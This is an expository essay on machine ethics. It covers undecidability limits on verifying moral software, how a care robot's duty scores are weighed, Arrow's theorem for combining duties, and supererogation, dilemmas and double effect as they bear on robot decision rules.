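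1. Exactly one choice is right. The guard should release her if the software never sends a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her if some input would make it do so.
2. The guard has the complete source code.
3. The software is deterministic, so the code settles which choice is right.
4. No program can determine, for every piece of software, whether some input would make it carry out a given instruction.

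It follows that for some software the robot will either decide wrongly or never decide.

The fourth premise depends on Alan Turing's *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always solve it. We could then write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own code. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Suppose D is given its own code. If D stops, H must have output yes, so D runs for ever. If D runs for ever, H must have output no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

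No guard can judge all switch software correctly, even if the engineer promises that the software always finishes quickly. For any program B, we can write switch software that runs B for *n* steps when its input has length *n*, and diverts the train if and only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes in time roughly proportional to the length of its input. B eventually stops if and only if some input makes the software divert the train, so a guard that could judge all such software could solve the halting problem.

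The proof is valid, but the guard could still judge most software correctly, and Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial. They also don't claim that a human guard would do better. A robot could test inputs one after another, and it would eventually find one that diverts the train if any existed. If none existed, it would keep testing forever while an innocent engineer remained in custody.

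Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Checking a proof always finishes, even though searching for one may not. A railway that installed only software with such a proof would reject some harmless programs, but it would not have to solve the halting problem.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to the agent's own reasoning. The argument concerns machines that infer their moral principles from data:

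1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation.
2. The knowledge such a machine acquires is too opaque for people to work out in advance whether it will always do so.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the agent will decide or go on calculating for ever.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the machine will always decide, so it is not a moral agent.

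In Passamonti's example, a drone is about to attack a military base when civilians gather there, so it starts to reconsider. If the calculation never ends, the drone carries on and strikes the base without having decided to.

The third step is the weak one. The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can often prove that a particular program stops. An engineer could give the drone a timer that aborts the attack if the drone has not decided within a second. The drone would then always do something definite, though not necessarily the best thing. Passamonti leaves open how far the argument applies to machines with explicit rules. The care robot makes only a limited number of comparisons in each situation, so it always stops.

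A third argument uses *Rice's theorem*, which applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. If being moral is such a property, no program can sort all programs into moral and immoral ones.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that whether a program is moral depends partly on how it computes, not only on its output. Suppose a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to avoid a cliff. A program that finds the right answer in an hour gives the same output as one that finds it in time, but only the faster one can help the children. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on a program's input-output behaviour, so it does not settle whether being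 moral is decidable. Fox does not claim that it is, and proves that some properties that can depend on how a program computes are undecidable.

In the railway example, the switch software always finishes quickly relative to the length of its input, yet no program can judge all such software. A fixed limit on the number of steps would make this possible in principle, provided someone has specified the acceptable answers. A program that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of its input, so only finitely many inputs can affect what it does. A checker could try all of those inputs, though there may be far too many in practice.

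### A robot with 1,024 situations

The care robot is a much easier case, because a program can list what the robot would do in every situation it can represent. This list settles any question about the robot's choice in a given situation. An ethicist could review all the situations in about 17 hours, at a minute each. The undecidability results concern programs with unlimited inputs, or agents like the railway guard that have to judge any program they are given.

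Proving what happens over time requires more information. Suppose the designers want to prove that a patient who keeps refusing a dose will eventually get a visit from the overseer. They have to specify which situations can follow which, and whether the overseer responds. There are at most 1,024², or 1,048,576, possible steps from one situation to the next, which a computer can search. The property will be false if the designers allow the microphone to miss every refusal, and a proof that assumes it never misses one may not apply to the real robot.

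A finite check can still take too long to finish. A robot with 40 perceptions instead of ten could face about 1.1 trillion situations. Bremner and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when they added a third task.

Even a complete check covers only what the robot can represent. For example, none of its ten perceptions records whether the patient is choking, so the robot could make the choice the ethicist approved in all 1,024 situations and still go to its charger while she is choking.

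These are the main guarantees, with the assumptions behind them:

| Guarantee | Assumptions | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| A unique best action gives one accepted set of arguments | The action strictly beats every other, and the filter does not remove it | Whether the scores and clauses are right |
| An action is justified exactly when no other strictly beats it | Every pair has a verdict or a tie, and the filter removes nothing | Whether there is an unbeaten action at all |
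| The aircraft chooses the least unethical plan | The plan order has no cycle | Whether its beliefs and the ranking of concerns are right |
| The Nao robot follows its version of Asimov's laws | There are at most three tasks, and with three, the comparisons are transitive | Whether its predictions are accurate and the laws are good ones |
| The robot on the grid saves a person it can safely reach | The world behaves like the grid | People it cannot reach, and physical robots |
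| The agent acts correctly in a chosen scenario | The designers agree on the right action and describe the scenario correctly | Scenarios nobody thought of |
| The care robot makes an approved choice in all 1,024 situations | The ethicist reviews every choice, and the tree and clauses stay the same | Anything its perceptions miss or get wrong |

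## Whether duties can be measured and weighed against each other

All of these guarantees treat the duty scores as given. If a score of 2 for harm and a score of 2 for autonomy have no common unit, a robot can follow its rule perfectly and still have no good reason for its choice.

### A 2 for harm and a 2 for autonomy

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), explain what the scores mean when a patient refuses treatment. For autonomy, −2 means forcing him to do something against his will, and −1 means questioning a decision that is not fully autonomous. For harm, −2 means letting great harm come to him, and −1 means letting some harm come to him. Each definition puts the steps of one duty in order, but neither relates a step of harm to a step of autonomy. This leads to an objection:

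1. The scores for a duty record only the order of its own steps.
2. Doubling every score for one duty would therefore describe the actions just as well.
3. Some rules give a different verdict after such a doubling.
4. Their verdicts therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

The equal-weight sum is one of these rules. In S₁, where the patient has refused her dose, charging, warning and seeking a task tie at −1. Doubling the scores for a single duty changes the totals as follows:

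| Duty doubled | Charge | Warn | Seek task | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | All three tie |
| Readiness | 0 | −1 | −2 | Charge |
| Harm | −2 | 0 | −2 | Warn |
| Good | −2 | −2 | 0 | Seek task |
| Autonomy | −1 | −2 | −1 | Charge and seek task tie |

Nothing about the patient changes from one row to the next. Some other rules survive the same test. Here are their results when the scores for doing good double:

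| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discard dominated actions | Charge, warn and seek task remain | The same |
| Lexicographic, harm first | Warn | The same |
| Fewest duties violated | Charge, warn, notify and seek task tie | The same |
| Best worst score | All tie except notify | Seek task |
| The robot's ten clauses | Warn | Warn and seek task, with no verdict between them |

Dominance and the lexicographic ordering use only the order of the scores, so they give the same results after any change that preserves that order. Counting violations gives the same result if all the scores are doubled, because zero stays zero, but it depends on where the ethicist puts the zero. If every action's score for doing good were one higher, then charging, warning and notifying would each violate one duty, and seeking a task would still violate two.

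The ten clauses fail because their minimums stay the same while the scores for good double. Warning originally scored two degrees lower than seeking a task on doing good, which is the largest gap clause 7 allows. After the doubling, the gap is four degrees. If the minimums for good also double, every verdict stays the same. Similarly, a weighted sum gives the same totals if the weight for good is halved.

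This is a good reply to the objection. The scores don't need a common unit, because the weights or minimums convert between them, and the ethicist's verdicts determine the conversion. In one of Anderson and Anderson's medication examples, the robot should not notify anyone when a patient declines a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, but it should when another patient declines a drug that would end debilitating symptoms. Both cases had the same scores until the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from 1 to 2. The 2 means enough extra benefit to change the verdict, not twice as much benefit.

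The conversion often doesn't have to be exact, either. Let *r*, *h*, *g* and *a* be positive weights for readiness, harm, good and autonomy. Warning comes first in S₁ whenever

$$2h > r + a \quad\text{and}\quad 2h + r > 2g + a.$$

If the other three weights are 1, any weight above 1 for harm is enough. A designer who is unsure about the weights can check whether the same action ranks first under all plausible weights.

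The robot's clauses come from one set of examples and its decision tree from another. If the ethicist means more by "much good" in one set than in the other, the robot will apply minimums to scores on a different scale, just as when only the scores doubled. The ethicist should therefore check the two sets against each other.

### Duties as voters

A designer who distrusts the size of the scores can still use their order. Each duty then ranks the actions, and combining the rankings is like counting votes. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats whole moral theories as voters within a single agent. Each theory's influence depends on how much credence the agent gives it, not on the scale of its numbers.

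The objection to this approach has three steps:

1. Without a common unit, duties provide only rankings of the actions.
2. An acceptable rule for combining rankings has to meet certain modest conditions.
3. No rule meets them all.

The third step is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose that two or more duties rank at least three actions, and that *R*ᵢ is the ranking by duty *i*. A rule *f* combines these into one complete and transitive ranking,

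$$R = f(R_1, \ldots, R_n).$$

Arrow proved that no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of rankings. The designer can't assume, for example, that the safest action will never be the worst for autonomy.
- *Pareto.* If every duty ranks one action above another, so does the final ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The final order of two actions depends only on how each duty ranks those two. How notifying compares with other actions makes no difference to whether warning ranks above charging.
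- *Non-dictatorship.* No duty is a *dictator*. A duty is a dictator if, whenever it ranks one action above another, the final ranking does too, whatever the other duties' rankings are.

A lexicographic ordering with harm first satisfies the first three conditions. It ranks the actions for any combination of scores. If every duty ranks one action above another, the ordering does too, because harm comes first. The order of two actions depends only on how each duty ranks those two. But harm is a dictator, because the other duties only break its ties.

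Majority rule has no dictator, but its results may not be transitive. Under this rule, one action beats another if more duties rank it higher than rank it lower. In S₁, charging ties with seeking a task, one duty to one, and seeking a task ties with warning, two to two. Transitivity would require charging to tie with warning, but charging beats warning because it is better on readiness and autonomy and worse only on harm.

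Majority rule can also produce a cycle of strict preferences. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, illustrates this by scoring the work of three philosophers:

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. Adding up the scores would put Dina first with 11, ahead of Ellie with 7 and Fumi with 3. Under majority rule, the size of Dina's lead on depth doesn't matter, so the cycle would remain even if her depth score were a million.

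Muñoz points out that the scores in this example are the same in every comparison, so the cycle comes entirely from the way the rule combines them. According to Muñoz, Kenneth May considered applying majority rule to one person's dimensions of preference in 1954, and Susan Hurley considered applying it to one person's ethical values in 1985. In 1986 Arrow and Hervé Raynaud examined its use in industrial decisions with several criteria.

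A points system violates independence instead. Suppose that, for each duty, an action gains a point for every action it outranks and loses one for every action that outranks it. In S₁ the totals are 5 for charging, 3 each for warning and seeking a task, 1 for notifying, −3 for engaging and −9 for reminding. If the robot's phone line fails, it can no longer notify, and the totals become 4 for charging, 3 for seeking a task and 2 for warning. Warning used to tie with seeking a task and now ranks below it, although neither action has changed.

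A rule could also pick the winner partly by chance, but *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* notes that such rules have serious problems. The care robot chooses again every hundredth of a second, so under such a rule it might keep switching between actions.

The better way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use degrees as well as rankings. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that the result comes partly from the assumption that different people's preferences are incomparable, which may not apply to AI systems. Duties are plausibly easier to compare than voters' preferences. Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, but a single ethicist can judge whether a patient's pain matters more than her refusal of treatment.

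Using the sizes of differences between actions avoids Arrow's theorem only if there is a conversion between duties. Suppose a rule uses only differentials, and its verdicts must stay the same however each duty is rescaled. Rescaling can turn a gain of 1 into a gain of any size, so the rule can use only the direction of each difference, and Arrow's theorem applies. A designer who rejects every conversion but still wants a complete and transitive ranking from such a rule must accept one duty as a dictator or give up the Pareto condition.

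Using degrees doesn't solve every problem. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* also describes results in which several attractive principles together imply a cycle, and the verdicts about the patient with the sore hip are a small example.

### Fifteen properties of a moral principle

Arrow's conditions are a way to assess a rule without first agreeing on its verdicts. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, do something similar for five principles that sort a robot's plans into permissible and impermissible ones:

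- *Utilitarianism* permits the plans with the best final state.
- *Hedonism* permits any plan whose final state is better than the starting state.
- *No new harm* permits plans that add no harm, apart from harms that every plan would leave at the end.
- *Remove harm* permits plans that remove every existing harm, apart from those that every plan would leave.
- *Harm avoidance* permits plans that leave no harm at all, old or new, with the same exception.

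They tested these principles against eight properties from ethics and seven from the theory of choice:

| Property | Meaning | Principles that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans with the same final state have the same status | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permissible one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | A plan at least as good as a permissible one is permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
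| Independence | A plan's permissibility does not depend on the alternatives | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | Every permissible plan improves on the starting state | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Only what the plan newly makes true matters | No new harm |
| Negative responsibility | Only what was already true and stays true matters | Remove harm |
| Harmlessness | A plan is permissible if a permissible plan leaves all the same harms or more | The three harm principles |
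| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | All five |
| Cut | Removing impermissible plans makes no permissible plan impermissible | All five |
| Aizerman | Removing impermissible plans makes no other plan permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Chernoff | Removing any other plans leaves a permissible plan permissible | All five |
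| Sen | If two lists share a plan that is permissible in both, any plan permissible among their shared plans is permissible in both | All five |
| Arrow | If a shorter list keeps a permissible plan, its permissible plans are exactly those it keeps from the longer list | All five |

Only utilitarianism always permits at least one plan. In Limarga and colleagues' example, a robot is in a burning building full of employees. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the fire will do more damage to the building the longer it burns. If injuries and damage both count as harms, harm avoidance permits no plan, because whether the robot evacuates the employees or fights the fire first, it allows a harm that the other order would avoid.

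The fire example also shows how harm avoidance fails the Aizerman property. If the robot has no extinguisher, the damage happens under every plan, so it no longer counts against evacuation. Evacuating becomes permissible because the robot has lost an option that was impermissible.

Utilitarianism avoids this, but it needs a single number for how good each final state is. Limarga and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare injured people with a burning building, and suggest another lexicographic ordering, which puts safety first and uses the damage to choose among the safest plans. The harm principles don't need such a number because each harm is either present or absent, but they sometimes permit nothing.

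The property named after Arrow concerns what happens when the list of options gets shorter. It is not a condition of his theorem, whose independence condition concerns how rankings combine. The care robot's principle violates the property if the robot may perform any unbeaten action. When three actions differ only in readiness, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first two are unbeaten. If the first becomes unavailable, neither of the other two beats the other, so the robot may now choose the action that scores 0.

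### When a reason changes sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *particularism*, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. For Ross, by contrast, a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. Dancy rejects the picture of reasons with fixed weights, which he calls "the kitchen scale model".

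For example, it is usually a reason to do something for a patient that she will enjoy it. But suppose she would enjoy using the robot to frighten her roommate. A particularist could say that her enjoyment makes this worse, not better. (A utilitarian would say that it still counts in favour but that the roommate's fear outweighs it.) The objection to GenEth runs as follows:

1. GenEth's clauses set no maximums, so doing better on a duty never counts against an action.
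2. Any feature that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another.
3. If a duty measures such a feature, the clauses will give the wrong verdict in some cases.

Anderson and Anderson would reply that the ethicist has missed a feature or used too narrow a scale, as they do whenever verdicts clash. In one of their examples, a patient doesn't want a drug of small benefit at the scheduled time, and the robot should not notify the overseer. Another patient doesn't respond when offered a drug of equally small benefit, and the robot should notify the overseer. Both cases had the same scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, so GenEth reported a contradiction. The ethicist resolved it by adding a duty to maximise interaction. For the silent patient, notifying then scored (0, 1, −1, 1) on harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction, and not notifying scored (0, −1, 1, −1).

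A particularist could say instead that the first patient's choice is a reason to leave her alone, and that the second patient made no choice to respect. The Andersons still score not notifying as 1 for autonomy in the second case and let interaction outweigh it. If autonomy were scored as 0 for both actions in that case, the contradiction would disappear without a new duty, and the clause "benefit ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −1" would support notifying. All three descriptions fit the two verdicts.

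The same dispute exists outside machine ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses killing an aggressor to save one's own life. Someone who believes in moral principles can say the right principle forbids killing except in self-defence. A particularist says the features of the case make the killing permissible, even if a principle with enough exceptions gives the same verdict.

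As it stands, the Andersons' reply can't be tested, because any two real cases differ in some way and the ethicist can always turn the difference into a duty. Dancy grants that the cases differ but denies that the difference has to count in the same direction everywhere.

The reply would be testable if the ethicist had to fix the duties in advance. She could score a large set of new cases before anyone gave a verdict, then count how often GenEth reported a contradiction. Scoring first would prevent her from giving the patient's enjoyment of her roommate's fear a −1 for doing good because she already knew the verdict. If new duties became rare as the cases accumulated, and duties introduced for one case helped with others, that would support the Andersons. If nearly every new batch needed another duty, that would support Dancy. The robot's duties increased from three to seven, but this is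 weak evidence because its tasks also expanded.

The care robot's decision tree can score the same action differently in different situations, as it does with reminding before and after a refusal, so the robot is less rigid than Dancy's objection suggests. A fact about an action can count for it in one situation and against it in another, as long as the tree distinguishes the two. Only the duties themselves must always count the same way, so the objection applies mainly to broad moral qualities such as considerateness. Particularists give the example of wiping a torturer's brow, which may be considerate but is no better for it.

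If particularism is right, it is hard to know which features a robot should perceive. Hicks (2014) describes a dispute over whether particularists can explain why pain seems morally more important than shoelace colour. Dancy and others have tried to explain the difference, while Alan Thomas accepts that the moral landscape is "flat". On Thomas's view, a designer has no general reason to have the robot perceive pain rather than shoelace colour. Dancy himself allows that principles can remind people what may matter, like a checklist. GenEth's duties could serve that purpose even if its clauses were unreliable.

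Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on verdicts, without giving it any principles, to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. He still argued that principles are important for revising moral beliefs, because they help people find the relevant difference between similar cases. GenEth prompts the ethicist for such a difference whenever two verdicts conflict.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

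Even if duties always count in the same direction, there may be no fact about which of two actions is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz called two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. A career in law and one as a clarinettist might be an example, if a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would not make law the better choice. On this view, better measurement can't show which option is better, because neither is.

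The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, and calls them *on a par*. Her argument assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of imaginary sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. A small improvement shouldn't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo too. The assumption about small improvements is the weak point, because many of them together may make two artists incomparable even if no single one can.

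Liao and colleagues have only one category, the tie, for pairs in which neither action ranks above the other, and Anderson and Anderson let the robot do any of the top-ranked actions. For a single choice, letting the robot do any of them works just as well if the actions are in fact incommensurable or on a par rather than equally good.

Over several choices, however, leaving two actions unranked can lead the robot to do something it ranks below an option it passed up. Suppose it is beside the bookshelf and could fetch the patient a book she would love, which scores 2 for good and 0 for autonomy. She has asked to be left in peace, and leaving her in peace scores 0 for good and 1 for autonomy. The other scores are all 0, and no clause ranks either action above the other. The robot leaves her in peace and crosses the room. Fetching the book would now use more of its battery and score −2 for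 readiness, but still no clause ranks either action above the other. The robot may therefore turn back and fetch the book, which is strictly worse under clause 5 than fetching it at the start.

If the two original actions had really been equal, the added drawback would have made fetching the book worse than leaving her in peace, and the robot would have stayed away. A designer can prevent this mistake by having the robot record the options it has passed up and reject any action that ranks below one of them. GenEth would also need to let the ethicist answer "neither" instead of naming the better action. The robot could then distinguish a real tie from a missing verdict, and ask a person when the stakes are high and there is time.

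## What a ranking of actions leaves out

Suppose an ethicist has settled every weight, so that an agent can always rank its actions from best to worst. The ranking determines what the agent should do, but not which of the other actions would have been wrong. People usually expect a moral theory to provide this information too. Philosophers represent it with a *rightness function*, which takes a list of available actions and returns the permissible ones. Every ranking yields a simple rightness function, on which an action is permissible if nothing on the list ranks higher. Several familiar moral ideas do not fit this kind of function.

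### Acts beyond duty

A nurse at the end of her shift can go home or stay for two hours with a frightened patient. Staying is better, so if only the best act is permissible, going home is wrong. Most people would instead call staying *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

One repair is to set a threshold below the best act. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, discusses a rule that permits any act producing at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If staying produces 100 units of well-being and going home produces 85, the nurse may do either.

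But a threshold does not capture the reason she is allowed to leave. Suppose she is in the middle of her shift with nothing else to do, and she goes off to read a magazine while the patient is frightened. The patient may be no worse off than if she had gone home in the evening. But leaving is wrong this time, because staying would not take up her own time, as it would in the evening.

Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, therefore gives each act two numbers. *Reasons* count in favour of an act. *Prerogatives* do not make an act any better, but they can justify doing it instead of something better. If *R*(*x*) is the strength of the reasons for act *x* and *P*(*x*) is the strength of the prerogative, then *x* is permissible if

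$$R(x) + P(x) \ge R(y) \quad \text{for every available act } y.$$

Suppose the reasons for staying are worth 5 and the reasons for leaving are worth 1. In the evening the nurse also has a prerogative to leave worth 10, which brings the total for leaving to 11, so she may go. During her shift she has no such prerogative, and 1 is less than 5, so she has to stay. Other philosophers think her interest in a free evening is an ordinary non-moral reason. On their view, staying is morally better but perhaps not better overall.

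A care robot probably doesn't need prerogatives. If it has no interests of its own, it gives up nothing by staying with a patient, so it needs no excuse for doing less than its best. A program that advises people does need them, because if it only ranked actions, it would advise the nurse to stay every evening and could not add that she was free to leave.

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) suggest another way to represent such advice, in which a second function picks out the permissible acts a saint or hero would choose. Those acts are supererogatory if duty also permits something less.

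### When every option is wrong

A robot has promised each of two patients that it will sit with them at eight o'clock, but it can be with only one. It goes to the patient who needs it more. In the 1960s the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that someone who acted for the best in such a conflict can still reasonably regret what they did, and may owe something to the person they let down.

Some philosophers hold that the agent sometimes acts wrongly whatever it does. In such a *moral dilemma*, the rightness function returns an empty set. A ranking cannot produce this result, because a finite list without cycles always contains an action that no other action outranks. Adopting a ranking therefore rules out dilemmas in advance. Brown accepts this because he finds dilemmas implausible.

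Brown argues that incomparable actions don't avoid this problem. If neither of two actions is at least as good as the other, one might conclude that neither is best and both are wrong. But for Brown, an action is one of the best if no other action is better, so it should not count as wrong under a theory that requires people to do what is best. Suppose I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take you to Salisbury Cathedral. If you later find that the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable, you have no complaint, because Stonehenge is not *more* impressive.

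A theory with absolute rights can produce dilemmas. Dietrich and List represent one such theory in which an act that violates a right is never at least as good as any other act, or even as itself, so murder is wrong even if it is the only act available.

An agent whose theory allows dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, still needs a ranking because it has to do something. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, gives the standard example that you ought not to murder, but if you are going to, you ought to do it gently. So a designer who believes in dilemmas can keep the ranking for choosing among wrong acts and label them as wrong.

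The value driven agent already holds much of the information that Williams thought important. In S₁, where the patient has refused her dose, warning her ranks first even though it scores −1 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. The robot leaves those two duties unmet, but it makes no further use of this information once it has sorted the list. To make amends, it would need a perception such as "let someone down" and a duty of reparation, which is on Ross's list of duties but not among the robot's seven. Apologising to the second patient could then rank first in the next situation, and the designer would not have to decide whether leaving her was wrong or only regrettable.

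The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules can conflict in some circumstances and still be consistent, if people can obey them all in others. Her example was a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules work for many pairs of cards but conflict when a red ace meets a black two. Marcus concluded that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer conflicts arise. The robot should have checked its diary before making the second promise, because a rule that compares actions only at eight o'clock can't prevent the conflict.

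### Killing one to prevent two killings

Suppose someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Many people think you still must not do it. A theory that only counts killings and ranks fewer above more implies that you should kill the one.

The problem is using one ranking for everybody. Suppose Ann violates a right in one possible world and Ben violates one in another, and nobody else does anything wrong in either. Under the ban on violating rights, Ann must choose the world where Ben is the violator, and Ben must choose the world where Ann is. No single ranking can represent both duties, because it would have to put each world above the other.

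An obvious remedy is to give Ann and Ben separate rankings, each with that person's own violations at the bottom. This is a standard move in *consequentializing*. The philosopher takes a theory that does not seem to be about bringing about the best outcome, identifies what the theory treats as morally important, and builds this into the ranking of outcomes until the verdicts match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who do this usually hope to keep consequentialism while avoiding most of utilitarianism's counterintuitive results. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which roughly becomes a rule that each agent must treat her own lies as infinitely bad.

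If this worked for every theory, consequentialism would say nothing in particular. Brown shows that it does not. On Brown's definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that the right acts are always those with the highest-ranked result. Brown proves that a theory has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Any two agents choosing from the same list have the same permissible options.
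- *No moral dilemmas.* Every list contains a permissible option.
- *Dominance.* If one option is right and another wrong on some list, the second is never right on any list that includes the first. (This is unrelated to one action scoring better than another on every duty.)

The ban on violating rights fails agent neutrality, and a theory of absolute rights can fail the second condition. The 80% rule, which counts an option as right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best option would, fails dominance. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cutoff falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right.

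Brown also considers letting the ranking depend on the agent. But an agent never has to compare a world from her own position with a world from someone else's, so many different rankings fit the same verdicts. There is then no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise.

This is a serious objection to consequentializing as a claim about what consequentialism is, but it should matter little to an engineer, because a robot needs only its own ranking. If the duty not to kill covers what the robot itself does and comes first in a lexicographic ordering, the robot is forbidden to kill.

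In a group of robots, it matters whether each robot counts only its own actions or the whole group's. Suppose one robot could restrain a patient now so that another robot won't have to restrain two patients later. If each robot counts only its own restraints, the first one refuses and two patients are restrained. A hospital that thinks of its robots as a single carer would probably want them to count the total.

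*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient now, but would then not have enough battery to get back to its charger. It will very probably have to resuscitate other people later, so maximising expected utility can make it leave to charge. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, partly because nobody would trust a robot that had walked away from a dying patient. They think no assignment of utilities is enough for this case, so they add explicit moral principles, ranked by priority, that rule out decisions like leaving the patient.

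Their claim about utilities is too strong. The designers could consequentialize again by adding "the robot has abandoned a dying patient" to the robot's description of the world and counting this as bad enough to outweigh the later deaths. A robot stranded with a flat battery cannot abandon anybody, so it would now maximise utility by staying. A better argument for the explicit principle is that people can read it and rely on it in advance.

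The two robots would also give different justifications for staying, even if they always did the same thing. As Dietrich and List point out, theories can agree on every verdict but disagree about what makes an act right. Since the Andersons want people to be able to question a machine's reasons, matching its verdicts is not enough for them.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

A doctor can give a dying patient one of two drugs. Drug A relieves his pain and shortens his life as a side effect. Drug B ends his pain only by killing him. Suppose he would die at the same time with either drug, and both score −2 for minimising harm, 3 for doing good and 0 for every other duty.

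Any rule based only on duty vectors must rank the two drugs equally. The principle of double effect distinguishes between them because only drug B involves harm as a means. To apply the principle, a program needs information about how the consequences depend on each other.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that keeps information a ranking of actions leaves out. The library, HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), describes a situation with a *causal agency model*, which contains the robot's possible actions and their chains of consequences. Each moral principle is a logical formula, and an action is permissible under the principle if the formula is true in the model. The library includes utilitarianism, double effect and a principle inspired by Pareto, so whether an action is permissible in a given model can depend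 on the principle used.

In a simplified model of this kind, the drugs look like this:

| | What causes his death | What causes the relief |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | The dose | The dose |
| Drug B | The dose | His death |

As in the trolley cases, removing the death shows whether it is a means. With drug A, the pain still goes away, so the death is a side effect. The drug also meets the principle's other conditions, with a total value of 3 − 2 = 1, so it is permissible. With drug B, the pain continues, so the death is a means and the principle forbids the drug.

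The scores also leave out intention. If the doctor gave drug A because she wanted the patient dead, the causes and scores would be the same, but the principle would forbid the act because she intended something bad. For a robot, the designer can treat its goals as its intentions.

Defining a means takes some care. In their work on plans, Lindner and colleagues criticise a definition that relies on the order of events. In their example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice both want some, then serves Bob before Alice. Under that definition, Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's getting hers, because the robot acts on his wish before it serves her. But Alice would get her tea even if Bob didn't want any, so his wish is not a means to her getting it.

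Removing every occurrence of an effect from a plan can also mislead. If a plan presses a light switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but removing just one does, which shows that the presses matter. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider removing every combination of occurrences.

Duty scores can rank these drugs correctly if the ethicist adds a duty not to use harm as a means, on which drug B would score −2 and drug A 0. But she has then done the causal reasoning herself, and will have to do it again for each new kind of case, whereas HERA can work it out from the model. The model must be accurate. The smart home that left its occupants in a fire had a good version of double effect but a poor description of what its lights did. A utilitarian, who sees no moral difference between the drugs, would count it in favour of the original scores that they treat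 the drugs alike.

### Adding an option

The philosopher Joe Horton devised a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large. It seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Yet if you could not reach the second child, saving the first would be permissible and heroic, so adding the option to save both seems to make saving only one wrong.

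Suppose that when you can save at most one child, you may save one or do nothing. When you can also save both, you may save both or do nothing, but saving only one is wrong. No single ranking of acts from best to worst, even with ties, can give these verdicts. Doing nothing would have to tie with saving one, because both are permissible in the first case, and with saving both, because both are permissible in the second. Two acts that tie with a third also tie with each other, so saving one would tie with saving both. But saving only one is wrong when you can save both, so it has to rank lower.

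A looser ordering can represent the case. Let saving both beat saving one, leave doing nothing incomparable with each, and permit any act that nothing beats. Muñoz's two numbers also work:

| | Reasons | Prerogative | Total | Permissible with all three options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| Save one | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Save both | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

The best act has reasons worth 10, and saving one is the only act whose total is less than 10. Without the third option, an act's total has to reach only 5, and both remaining acts meet that threshold.

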